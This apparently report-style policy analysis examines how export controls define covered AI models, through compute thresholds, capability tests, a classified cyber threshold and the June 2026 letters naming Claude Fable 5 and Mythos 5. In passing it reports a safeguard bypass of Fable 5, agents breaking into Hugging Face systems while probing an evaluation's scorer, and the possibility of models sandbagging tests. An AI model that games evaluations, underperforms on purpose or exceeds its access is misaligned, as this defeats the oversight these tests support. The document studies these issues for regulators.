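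Improvements after pre-training further weaken the link between training compute and capability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and other enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. By those estimates, an enhanced model pre-trained with 10^25 operations could perform like an unenhanced one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. A threshold of 10^26 could therefore cover the unenhanced model but not the equally capable enhanced one.

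Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for ability and an even cruder one for risk, but they reply that Hooker misjudged what thresholds are for. In their view, regulators should use a threshold as a first filter to choose which models to examine, then use tests of those models to decide what the developer has to do. They thought the 2023 executive order and the EU's AI Act largely followed this approach. Transformer likewise argued that compute alone should not determine whether a company may release a model.

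This is a convincing defence of a reporting duty, but 4E091 required a licence for a model that crossed the threshold, whether or not anyone had found it dangerous. For most of the world, officials would apply a presumption of denial. The entry excluded models no better than the best published one, but otherwise had no second stage in which a developer could show that its model was harmless.

One can still defend the entry as a precaution. Heim and Koessler would allow precautionary measures based on compute if regulators can lift those that prove unnecessary. An export licence requirement partly meets this condition, since officials can grant a licence after examining the model. Weights also call for more caution than most products because a government cannot get them back. Whether this justifies the entry depends on how readily officials would have approved harmless models, which the department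 never tested.

### Falling compute requirements

Developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability, so even a threshold that matched the dangerous models perfectly at first would gradually stop matching them. If the compute needed for a given level of ability starts at 10^26 operations and falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it is 10^26 / r^t.

Researchers have not agreed on a value for r. If the requirement falls threefold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, slightly less than the training compute of the model with 50 billion active parameters in the worked example. If the requirement falls sixfold a year, it will take only about 2.8 × 10^24. Estimates of the rate differ partly because researchers measure different things. Studies of test scores include the gains from fine-tuning and reinforcement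 learning, but studies of how well models predict text miss most of them.

The largest Chinese model released by October 2026 was trained with about a fifth of the threshold compute. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold a year, a training run of that size would be enough to match what 10^26 operations can produce today after about 18 months, or after about 11 months if it falls sixfold. Both figures assume that the developer has access to the latest methods, which companies increasingly keep secret.

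Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to react. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the restriction. If a government wants to keep a particular ability, such as help with biological weapons, from certain recipients, a fixed threshold will eventually fail because models below it will have that ability. The Bureau of Industry and Security was mainly concerned with the most advanced models at any given time. It expected foreign developers to keep catching up and thought that controls on general-purpose models behind the frontier would be ineffective. On that view, it matters little if a model with last year's abilities falls below the threshold.

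More training compute may no longer mean a more capable model, even at the frontier. In 2024, Transformer observed that the leading language models were consistently the ones with the most training compute. But according to Epoch AI, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, a less capable model released six months earlier. OpenAI appears to have put more of its effort into post-training. A threshold set just below GPT-4.5's training compute might therefore have restricted GPT-4.5 but not the more capable GPT-5.

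Training compute thresholds also don't account for the compute used to run a model after training. Many current models reason at length before they answer, and they often do better with more time. The same weights can therefore be more or less capable depending on how much the user is willing to spend on running them. A foreign buyer with many chips could get more out of a model below the threshold than a buyer with few chips could get out of one above it.

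Transformer suggested that regulators could also count the compute a model uses to answer questions. This would be difficult in an export rule because training compute is fixed once the weights are finished, while the compute spent on answers depends on the customer. Drafters would have to choose a standard amount per question, and an exporter would have no way to know whether the recipient would keep to that amount.

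The public usually cannot tell how close the leading closed models of 2026 are to a threshold, because the developers have not published their training compute. A government can demand the figures from companies within its jurisdiction, but researchers and journalists have to infer them from clues such as a developer's chips, spending and prices. These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Outsiders can make better estimates for open-weight models, which 4E091 did not cover, because anyone can count the parameters and developers often disclose the number of training tokens.

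## Thresholds set by capability

A capability threshold covers a model based on what it can do, regardless of how much computation went into it. Officials need access to the model and a way to test it, but not the developer's compute figures. Drafters can define the threshold by describing a dangerous ability, setting a score on a named test, or comparing the model with its rivals.

### Why test ability directly

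A capability threshold tracks danger more closely than a compute threshold does. It can cover the small biological models and efficiently trained models that 4E091 would have missed, and it keeps its meaning as training gets cheaper. A model that can break into a bank's computers is equally dangerous whether training it took 10^24 or 10^26 operations.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, rank three kinds of evidence by accuracy and cost. Training compute is the cheapest and least accurate. Benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, rank higher on both, and tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons, rank highest. Toh and Jain would give the tests for dangerous abilities the most weight in deciding which models need the tightest controls.

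*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent inspections of AI companies, explains that regulators have more often used compute, revenue or spending than capability because these proxies, though imperfect, are easier to administer and more predictable for the companies. *The Once and Future Fable 5*, a blog post that discusses a bill with a capability threshold, calls the approach "tricky but in theory great".

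### Descriptions of dangerous abilities

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (October 2023) used a threshold of 10^26 operations. It also defined a "dual-use foundation model" in words, as a model that met five conditions.

- Its developer had trained it on broad data.
- It generally used self-supervision, which means that it learned from raw data without people labelling the examples.
- It had at least tens of billions of parameters.
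- It was useful in a wide range of contexts.
- It showed high performance at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

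If an official applied this definition to a chatbot with 70 billion parameters, the developer could confirm the first four conditions in an afternoon. To test the fifth, evaluators might give difficult laboratory-planning problems to two groups of non-experts, one with access to the model and the other with only a search engine. If experts judged 30 percent of the first group's plans workable and 20 percent of the second group's, the official would still have to decide whether a difference of ten percentage points means the model makes weapons "substantially" easier to build, and whether a plan on paper predicts success in a laboratory. Careful officials could disagree about both, and more testing might not settle it because the definition contains no number.

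The words about modification make the official's job even harder, because the official must also judge versions of the model that nobody has built. Without those words, however, a developer could escape the definition by training its model to refuse dangerous requests, even if a customer could undo that training in a day.

The order supplemented this definition with technical conditions, because companies had to report on models they only intended to build, which nobody could test yet. It directed the Commerce Department to define those conditions, and until then the reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. The lower threshold probably covered some models that the verbal definition left out, because a model of biological sequences has not learned from broad data and may be fairly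 small. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

Congress has continued to consider tests stated in words rather than numbers, usually with an agency to interpret them. Legisletter's *H.R. 8094* describes a 2026 bill that would cover a model if it performed at levels that could pose serious risks, among other triggers, and would have the Federal Trade Commission write the detailed rules. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Department decide which models it covers, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*.

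AI companies use similar descriptions in their own safety policies. Toh and Jain note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all defined capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and limits on deployment. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved its highest cyber level, Critical, for abilities such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached this level, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

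An export rule covering models that might have an ability would have applied to Astra in early August, but OpenAI could have sent the weights abroad for another 25 days, until September, if the rule covered only models known to have it.

Small differences in wording also matter. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Executive Order 14110 might not have covered this ability either, because its relevant example concerned non-experts. Officials could have argued, however, that the list of examples was not exhaustive.

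Copying a company's threshold into law would be risky. OpenAI wrote the description of Critical and can change it, and it also tested Astra and reached the verdict. It had some freedom over what to do next. According to Axios, it released Astra but planned to limit the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. If the same verdict made foreign sales illegal, the company would have a strong financial reason to find that its model fell short of the threshold.

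### Scores on a named test

A fixed score is simple to apply. The rule specifies a test and a minimum score, and a model is covered if evaluators find that it reaches that score. Drafters must use judgement beforehand, in choosing a test whose results are relevant to danger. Many well-known benchmarks measure school knowledge or puzzle-solving, which a government has little reason to keep within its borders.

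A model's score on a capability test can depend on the harness, the software that presents the tasks to the model and passes its moves back. ARC-AGI-3 is a test in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) published two scores for Astra on the same day. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with a harness that used features OpenAI had designed to help the model manage its memory of the game. A rule with a threshold of 80 percent would have covered Astra only on the higher score.

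Supporters of capability tests can reply that evaluators should fix the protocol in advance, so that every developer knows which score counts. The rule could specify the harness, the version of the test, the number of attempts and the computing power the model may use to answer. In this case, drafters could choose the standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models.

Using a standard harness makes the score repeatable, but it may understate what the model can do for a foreign buyer, because anyone who obtains the weights can write a better harness. Drafters could instead count the highest score that anyone achieves. But a model could then cross the threshold months after its developer had lawfully exported it, because someone else had written a better harness.

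Chance also affects scores. If a model answers a fraction p of n questions correctly, and the questions are a random sample of those the test could have contained, the standard error is:

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The corrected version of FrontierMath's hardest tier, which Epoch AI published in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), has 43 advanced mathematics problems. A score of 50 percent on 43 problems has a standard error of about 7.6 percentage points, so a model that scored 50 percent could easily have scored 43 or 57 on an equally difficult set. A rule can give a definite answer by specifying the exact set of problems, but luck will then partly determine whether models near the threshold are covered. Halving the error takes four times as many questions, which is expensive when each question needs a human volunteer or a day in a laboratory.

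Some benchmark problems are flawed. Epoch AI's update addressed errors in 42 percent of FrontierMath problems. OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, concentrating on those that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of the audited problems had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training (known as contamination), so a high score can partly reflect memory.

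Evaluators can fix a faulty test, but scores on the new version are not comparable with scores on the old one. A regulator would have to decide whether the same score still indicated the same ability, and whether to reclassify models that had passed or failed because of the errors.

Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right. In July 2025 the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath was about 5 percent. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the corrected version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A fixed threshold still works on a saturated benchmark, since a model that scores 97 percent has clearly passed a threshold of 50 percent, but officials can no longer use the test to set a higher one. If they leave the threshold where it is, it will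 cover more models each year as cheaper ones catch up, whereas a fixed compute threshold will miss models that reach the same capability with less compute than it specifies.

### The classified threshold of June 2026

US Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, relies on test results that the public cannot see. It directs several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and the security of sensitive government systems, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order does not give a numerical threshold or describe the required level of capability any further.

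The order sets up a voluntary framework and does not restrict exports. Developers can ask whether a model qualifies while they are still building it. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only", because the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models ten days after the order.

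The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not released the framework on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). A month later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the choice of covered models among the things outsiders still did not know. Politico reported that the vetting would focus on top-tier American products and exempt cheaper software, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*.

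Keeping a capability test secret has some advantages. Developers cannot train on questions they have never seen, and publishing a detailed list of cyber tasks might help attackers. Semafor's columnist thought the government could reasonably want to keep its knowledge of new cyber abilities private, but he doubted that it had much to hide yet, because researchers still understand these models poorly.

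Outsiders cannot tell whether a secret test is any good. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, so nobody else with technical expertise can catch errors. It recommends that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI companies for money, assess the models first. Secrecy can also favour large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says that large companies have read the rules, while open-source developers had little chance to preview them.

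De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export controls have long combined public thresholds with secret assessments. Encryption rules, for example, gave key length in bits, while the government kept its own methods classified. She suggests combining classified tests for AI with a public screen based on compute or capability. The screen would have to use something developers can measure themselves, because a company that knew only that the pass mark on a secret test was 60 percent would learn very little about whether its model was covered.

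### Position relative to other models

A relative threshold covers the best models at any given time. Brundage and colleagues count a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if it is no more than a year behind the best on a wide range of benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a similar definition, which covers any general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been in wide use for at least 12 months.

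To apply the definition by Brundage and colleagues, officials would need both an index that combines several benchmarks and a record of the best score on that index at each date. They would look up when a model first reached the score of the model in question. If that was less than a year ago, the model is covered. For example, if the best score is 160 points today and was 145 a year ago, a model with 150 points is covered.

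If progress had been slower and the record a year ago had already been 157, the model with 150 points would be exempt, although its abilities would be the same. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a slowdown would leave very few systems covered and that faster progress would bring in more. The number of systems covered could rise again, though, if a slowdown gave rivals time to catch up.

A model's coverage also expires. If the record was rising by 15 points a year when it passed 145, the cut-off will reach 150 in about four months, and the developer can then export the model freely. Expiry makes sense if the government wants to protect a lead over foreign rivals. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned similarly when it excluded from 4E091 any model no better than the best published one. Expiry makes much less sense if the goal is to stop the spread of a particular danger, because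 a model that can help build a biological weapon is still dangerous after a better one appears.

Brundage and colleagues also have doubts about their definition because they see problems with relying on any single threshold. General benchmarks can also miss a model that is dangerous in one field but poor at everything else, so they suggest adding separate thresholds for specific risks. They chose a relative definition partly to make clear that a model's abilities matter rather than the inputs to its training, and they describe this as suitable at least for exploratory research and policy discussions. They add that anyone who writes the definition into law should make sure it can be changed later.

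The Center for American Progress describes frontier models as those that match or exceed today's most advanced models, and calls this "a moving relative benchmark". Under a literal reading, a model would leave the category as soon as a better one came out. Under a ranking test, such as the top-ten test in China's draft, a model can also suddenly lose its status because a rival launches a new product.

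A fixed protocol helps less here than with a score, because evaluators have to apply it to every serious competitor, including some foreign companies with no reason to cooperate. Brundage and colleagues, for example, knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release. Evaluators can test a foreign model once it is on sale, but they may have to use an API with the developer's safeguards in place. The index also needs new benchmarks as old ones become saturated, and each change could alter how the models rank.

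### Tests that a model can recognise

AI companies normally want high test scores, so researchers worry mostly about inflated ones. An export restriction with a capability threshold reverses this incentive, because a company that wants to sell abroad would prefer its model to score below the threshold. It could train the model to do badly on a published test while keeping the ability, much as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions when they detected an official test.

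A model might also behave differently without any such instruction. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. METR, a research organisation that studies what AI models can do, investigated the attack and concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. This does not show that they would fail a test on purpose, but a model that knows it is being graded could do so.

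Specifying the test protocol can make the problem worse, because the more exactly a rule describes a test, the easier it is for a developer to prepare for it and for a model to recognise it. To counter this, evaluators can use hidden questions, disguise the test as ordinary work, or train a copy of the model to perform as well as it can. Brundage and colleagues likewise want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming. But each of these methods reduces what developers can know in advance or requires access to the weights.

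A capability test is better at showing that a model belongs under a restriction than at clearing it for export. A model that finds and exploits a new flaw in a well-defended system clearly has that ability. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or may have had a poor harness, too little time or an incentive to underperform.

### Results that arrive after training

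A developer cannot test a model before training it, so it may spend hundreds of millions of dollars without knowing whether it can sell the model abroad. Evaluators can reduce the uncertainty by testing checkpoints during training or extrapolating from smaller models, but an ability may appear late in training or only after fine-tuning.

The delay is less serious for an export restriction than for a duty to report planned models, because finished weights do not exist until training ends. A government can then require a test before the weights leave the country. That test comes too late if the developer trains the model in a foreign data centre, because the weights are already abroad. Foreign employees may also work with the weights throughout training, which matters if the restriction includes deemed exports.

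Test results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. In an export rule, the test protocol would have to specify which updates require a new test. Testing every update would leave a company that improves its model weekly permanently waiting for results, but if only major updates were tested, several small ones could take the model past the threshold unnoticed.

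### One model under two levels of safeguards

Companies sometimes sell essentially the same model with different safeguards. A law firm's analysis on Mondaq (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 as essentially Mythos with guardrails for public use. If an evaluator asked each model to attack a computer network, the test would mostly show whether Fable 5 refused, but it would show whether Mythos 5 was able to do it. A rule based on scores from such tests could cover Mythos 5 and exempt Fable 5, even though their underlying abilities were much the same.

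If the restriction concerns weights, evaluators should test the model without its safeguards, because whoever receives the weights can remove them. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing power. Executive Order 14110 likewise did not exempt a model from its definition for having safeguards. A fixed protocol works well here because the rule can require a test without safeguards, though for a closed model only the developer can supply such a version.

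API access is different because customers get the model with its safeguards on and cannot change the weights. Evaluators must therefore test how easily someone can get around the safeguards. This was apparently the issue with Fable 5, as the analysis on Mondaq attributes the Commerce Department's action to reports that users could override the safeguards. Test results can change from week to week as people discover new tricks and the developer blocks them, so a model could move in and out of scope without any change to its weights. A rule that listed the tricks evaluators must try would soon be out of date, and developers would block everything on the list.

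## Restrictions that name particular models

A government can name the models it wants to restrict instead of relying on compute figures or test scores. The US Commerce Department did this in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), anyone could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a few trusted partners, who used it to defend computer systems against attack.

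### The letter of 12 June

The department used an is-informed letter. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that the licence requirement in such a letter applies immediately, so the Bureau of Industry and Security does not have to propose a regulation and invite comments first. The bureau had mostly used these letters for AI hardware. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), Nvidia received such letters about sales to China as recently as 2025.

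News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, quotes the main sentence of the unpublished letter, which Bloomberg obtained. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before any export, reexport or transfer of "the Mythos or Fable models to any destination worldwide", or to any foreign person anywhere. The term "foreign person" covers organisations incorporated abroad as well as individuals. The requirement would last "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties for violations.

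The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship, presumably so that it could distinguish users by nationality if it had to.

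In his letter, Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models, according to Freifeld, who saw a copy for Reuters. The letter did not describe the evidence. The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

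The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that it made a cyber weapon operable, and that the administration acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said on 12 June that the technique essentially amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, and that a demonstration it had seen found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known.

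### What the department withdrew

Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, removed the licence requirement for giving Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex and to the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. It left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards. The department had approved a short list of recipients for Mythos 5, whereas Fable 5 was meant for the public. Axios reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

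A third letter, on 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports that Lutnick wrote online that the department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". S&P Global (2026) called the outcome a partial reversal, which fits the second letter but not the third.

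Some constraints outlasted the licence requirement. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) describes three commitments by Anthropic listed in the third letter: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to require licences again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but it set no criteria for doing so and promised no hearing or appeal. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to further partners, but it continued to coordinate with the government about which ones could have it.

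### The two legal grounds

Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the bureau inform a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries or serve their purposes.

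Each provision fits the letter imperfectly. Section 744.22 concerns a group of countries that includes China and Russia, but the letter applied to every foreign person, including a Canadian working in Anthropic's offices. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, accepts that the models' reported abilities give the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But it finds no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence regardless of the user's country or purpose.

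The difficulty with section 4817 is procedural, because it requires the department to follow an interagency and public notice process before treating something as an emerging technology. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick to ask whether the department had done so (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary, because is-informed letters do not need the sign-off from other departments that licence applications do. This may be true of is-informed letters in general, but it does not settle what section 4817 requires.

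Lawyers also thought it was new to treat the model itself as a controlled item. The 2025 rule had covered only the weights, whereas the letter named the models. Mayer Brown points out that the regulations define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use another item, and that the letter never identified that item.

The claim that access is an export was even more surprising. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau advised companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if they received no code or technology. Users of a chatbot see neither its weights nor its code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also notes that the bureau said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as releasing it. In January 2026 the House passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to remote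 access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked this power.

The government's best counterargument is probably distillation, since a foreign laboratory that trained its own model on a chatbot's answers might eventually get much of what the weights contain. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer converts it into object code, which people generally can't. The deemed export rule covers source code but not object code, even though a determined engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code. If that possibility doesn't make object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's answers one.

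Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that the model's answers are themselves technology if they contain information needed to build a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. This avoids the problem of release, since the user plainly receives the answer. But the theory supports restricting those answers better than it supports restricting the whole model, because most of the model's answers have nothing to do with cyberattacks. To restrict the whole model, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate those answers from the rest.

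Rozenshtein nevertheless considered the legal framework plausible on its face, and the main challenge to the order ended without a ruling on the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Spencer Fane represented Legion, so the firm's criticism of the letters comes from an interested party.

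The department could have avoided the argument about models and technology by restricting only the weights, as ECCN 4E091 did on paper. But that would have affected foreign employees who worked with the weights and left millions of foreign users with access to the models.

### What a name covers

Naming the models makes a restriction's scope very simple. Anthropic could identify the covered products from the letter within minutes, without counting operations, running a benchmark or deciding whether Fable 5 was an AI model. A name can also distinguish between two products that a compute threshold would treat alike, so the department could lift the restriction on Mythos 5 for certain customers and keep it on Fable 5. This distinction only makes sense for access, though. If Anthropic had been sending weights abroad, the name on the file would not have affected what the recipient could do with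 it.

The test becomes less certain when the developer changes the product. [9to5Mac reported] that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, two months after the restrictions ended. If the letter of 12 June had still been in force, whether it covered the new version would have depended on how one read it. Harvard Law Review quotes a passage that imposes the requirement on "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model", which excludes Fable 5.1. The sentence in Bloomberg's report refers more loosely to "the Mythos or Fable models". If that meant two families of models, it would cover both Fable 5.1 and an earlier Mythos model that Anthropic had held back from wide release.

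The narrow reading seems more natural, because the loose phrase is probably shorthand for the two models named elsewhere in the letter. Anthropic evidently read it that way, since it announced that access to all its other models would continue. But a company facing criminal penalties would have been unwise to release Fable 5.1 abroad without asking first, and the department could have sent another letter covering that model the same evening. For a developer already in dispute with the government, the threat of a new letter may restrict the next version almost as effectively as a clause that covers it.

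A version number is also a poor indicator of how dangerous a model is. Fable 5.1 might have had the same weakness as Fable 5, or Anthropic might have fixed it. In June, Anthropic added the new classifier but kept the name. The restriction on Fable 5 continued until officials lifted it, because the scope clause did not depend on whether the safeguards worked.

If Anthropic had put Fable 5 back on sale as "Claude Story", with the same weights and safeguards, a court would probably have held that the letter still applied. Whether the letter should cover a fine-tuned version is a harder question. If Anthropic had trained Fable 5 further on medical records and sold the result to hospitals under a new name, some of the weights would have changed, but the model would probably have kept most of its abilities, including its skill at finding software flaws. The department could have added "and any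 model derived from them" to the letter, but then someone would have had to decide how much training turns one model into another.

The clause does not cover rival models, even if their abilities are similar. When Anthropic repeated the tasks in the Amazon report, it found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Foreigners could still use all of these models while Fable 5 was unavailable. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position.

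The government could reply that these tests compared the wrong thing. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards, so a better bypass might have exposed abilities that GPT-5.5 lacked. This is a reasonable ground for treating Fable 5 differently, but it amounts to a capability threshold. Because the letter did not state one, OpenAI could not have used the letter to work out whether its next model was at risk of restriction.

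OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, also faced limits. On 26 June the company released it to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Mayer Brown describes this as a response to a government request and mentions no licence requirement. Two leading developers therefore had new models restricted to approved customers on the same day, but only one is known to have received a letter.

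### Speed and unpublished law

Supporters of the letter can argue that the threat appeared too quickly for a published regulation with a comment period. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and hostile intelligence services could have started using the bypass as soon as they learned of it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who said the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. Kessler denied that a complaint from another company had decided the matter and told the committee that the action rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

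A letter is also quicker to undo than a rule. The department imposed and lifted this restriction in 18 days, whereas repealing the 2025 rule took a year and a half.

Critics mainly object that people outside the government could check very little. Anthropic says that the letter contained no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of the bypass by the time it switched the models off. The four House members asked whether the department had tested every model against the same standard, what would persuade it to restore access, and whether it planned to send similar letters to other developers. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies, when it should use transparent rules that apply equally to everyone. Other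 developers had no fair notice of what might lead the government to send them a similar letter.

The power to name one company's product also makes it easier to punish a company for unrelated reasons. Anthropic was already in a legal dispute with the administration, having refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. This doesn't prove that officials acted in bad faith, and the Amazon report may well have alarmed them. But because the order named its model, Anthropic could only ask the department to change its mind. Under a general threshold, it could at least have argued that its model fell below the limit or that a rival's exceeded it.

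Consulting officials before the release did not protect the company either. It had worked with the government on testing Fable 5, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the launch. CEPA, a think tank, objects that officials then used a mechanism designed for foreign adversaries to disable a model they had already reviewed.

These restrictions also create risks for foreign customers. A bank in Frankfurt that builds its fraud checks on a US model now has to consider that it could suddenly lose access. William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that overly strict controls encourage buyers to switch to foreign alternatives, even inferior ones, and encourage other countries to develop them. He adds that overly loose controls let adversaries obtain dangerous technology, and he sees no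 clear way out of the dilemma.

The case for speed is strongest in the first few days, when officials may know about a threat but not yet how serious it is. The need for speed is a much weaker reason for the department to have left the requirement open-ended and never published its criteria, because a letter that expired after two weeks unless the department gave reasons would have taken effect just as fast.

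### Rules since the summer

Kessler said in July that he expected the government to develop more rules on the release of frontier models. Mayer Brown had suggested that the bureau could do so by adding a temporary entry to its control list, in a category called 0Y521, once it had identified the technical features that worried it, giving every developer the same description to read.

On 15 November, BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access to chips. It lets the bureau inform a company that it needs a licence for chips that might end up in certain data centres (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). This provision extends the use of is-informed letters to more chip sales, but it does not name any AI model.

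The rule also set no new threshold for models to replace ECCN 4E091. The department can still send letters about particular models, and other developers may have received one without the public knowing. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they decline to share them with the government under June's voluntary framework.

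## Published weights and modified models

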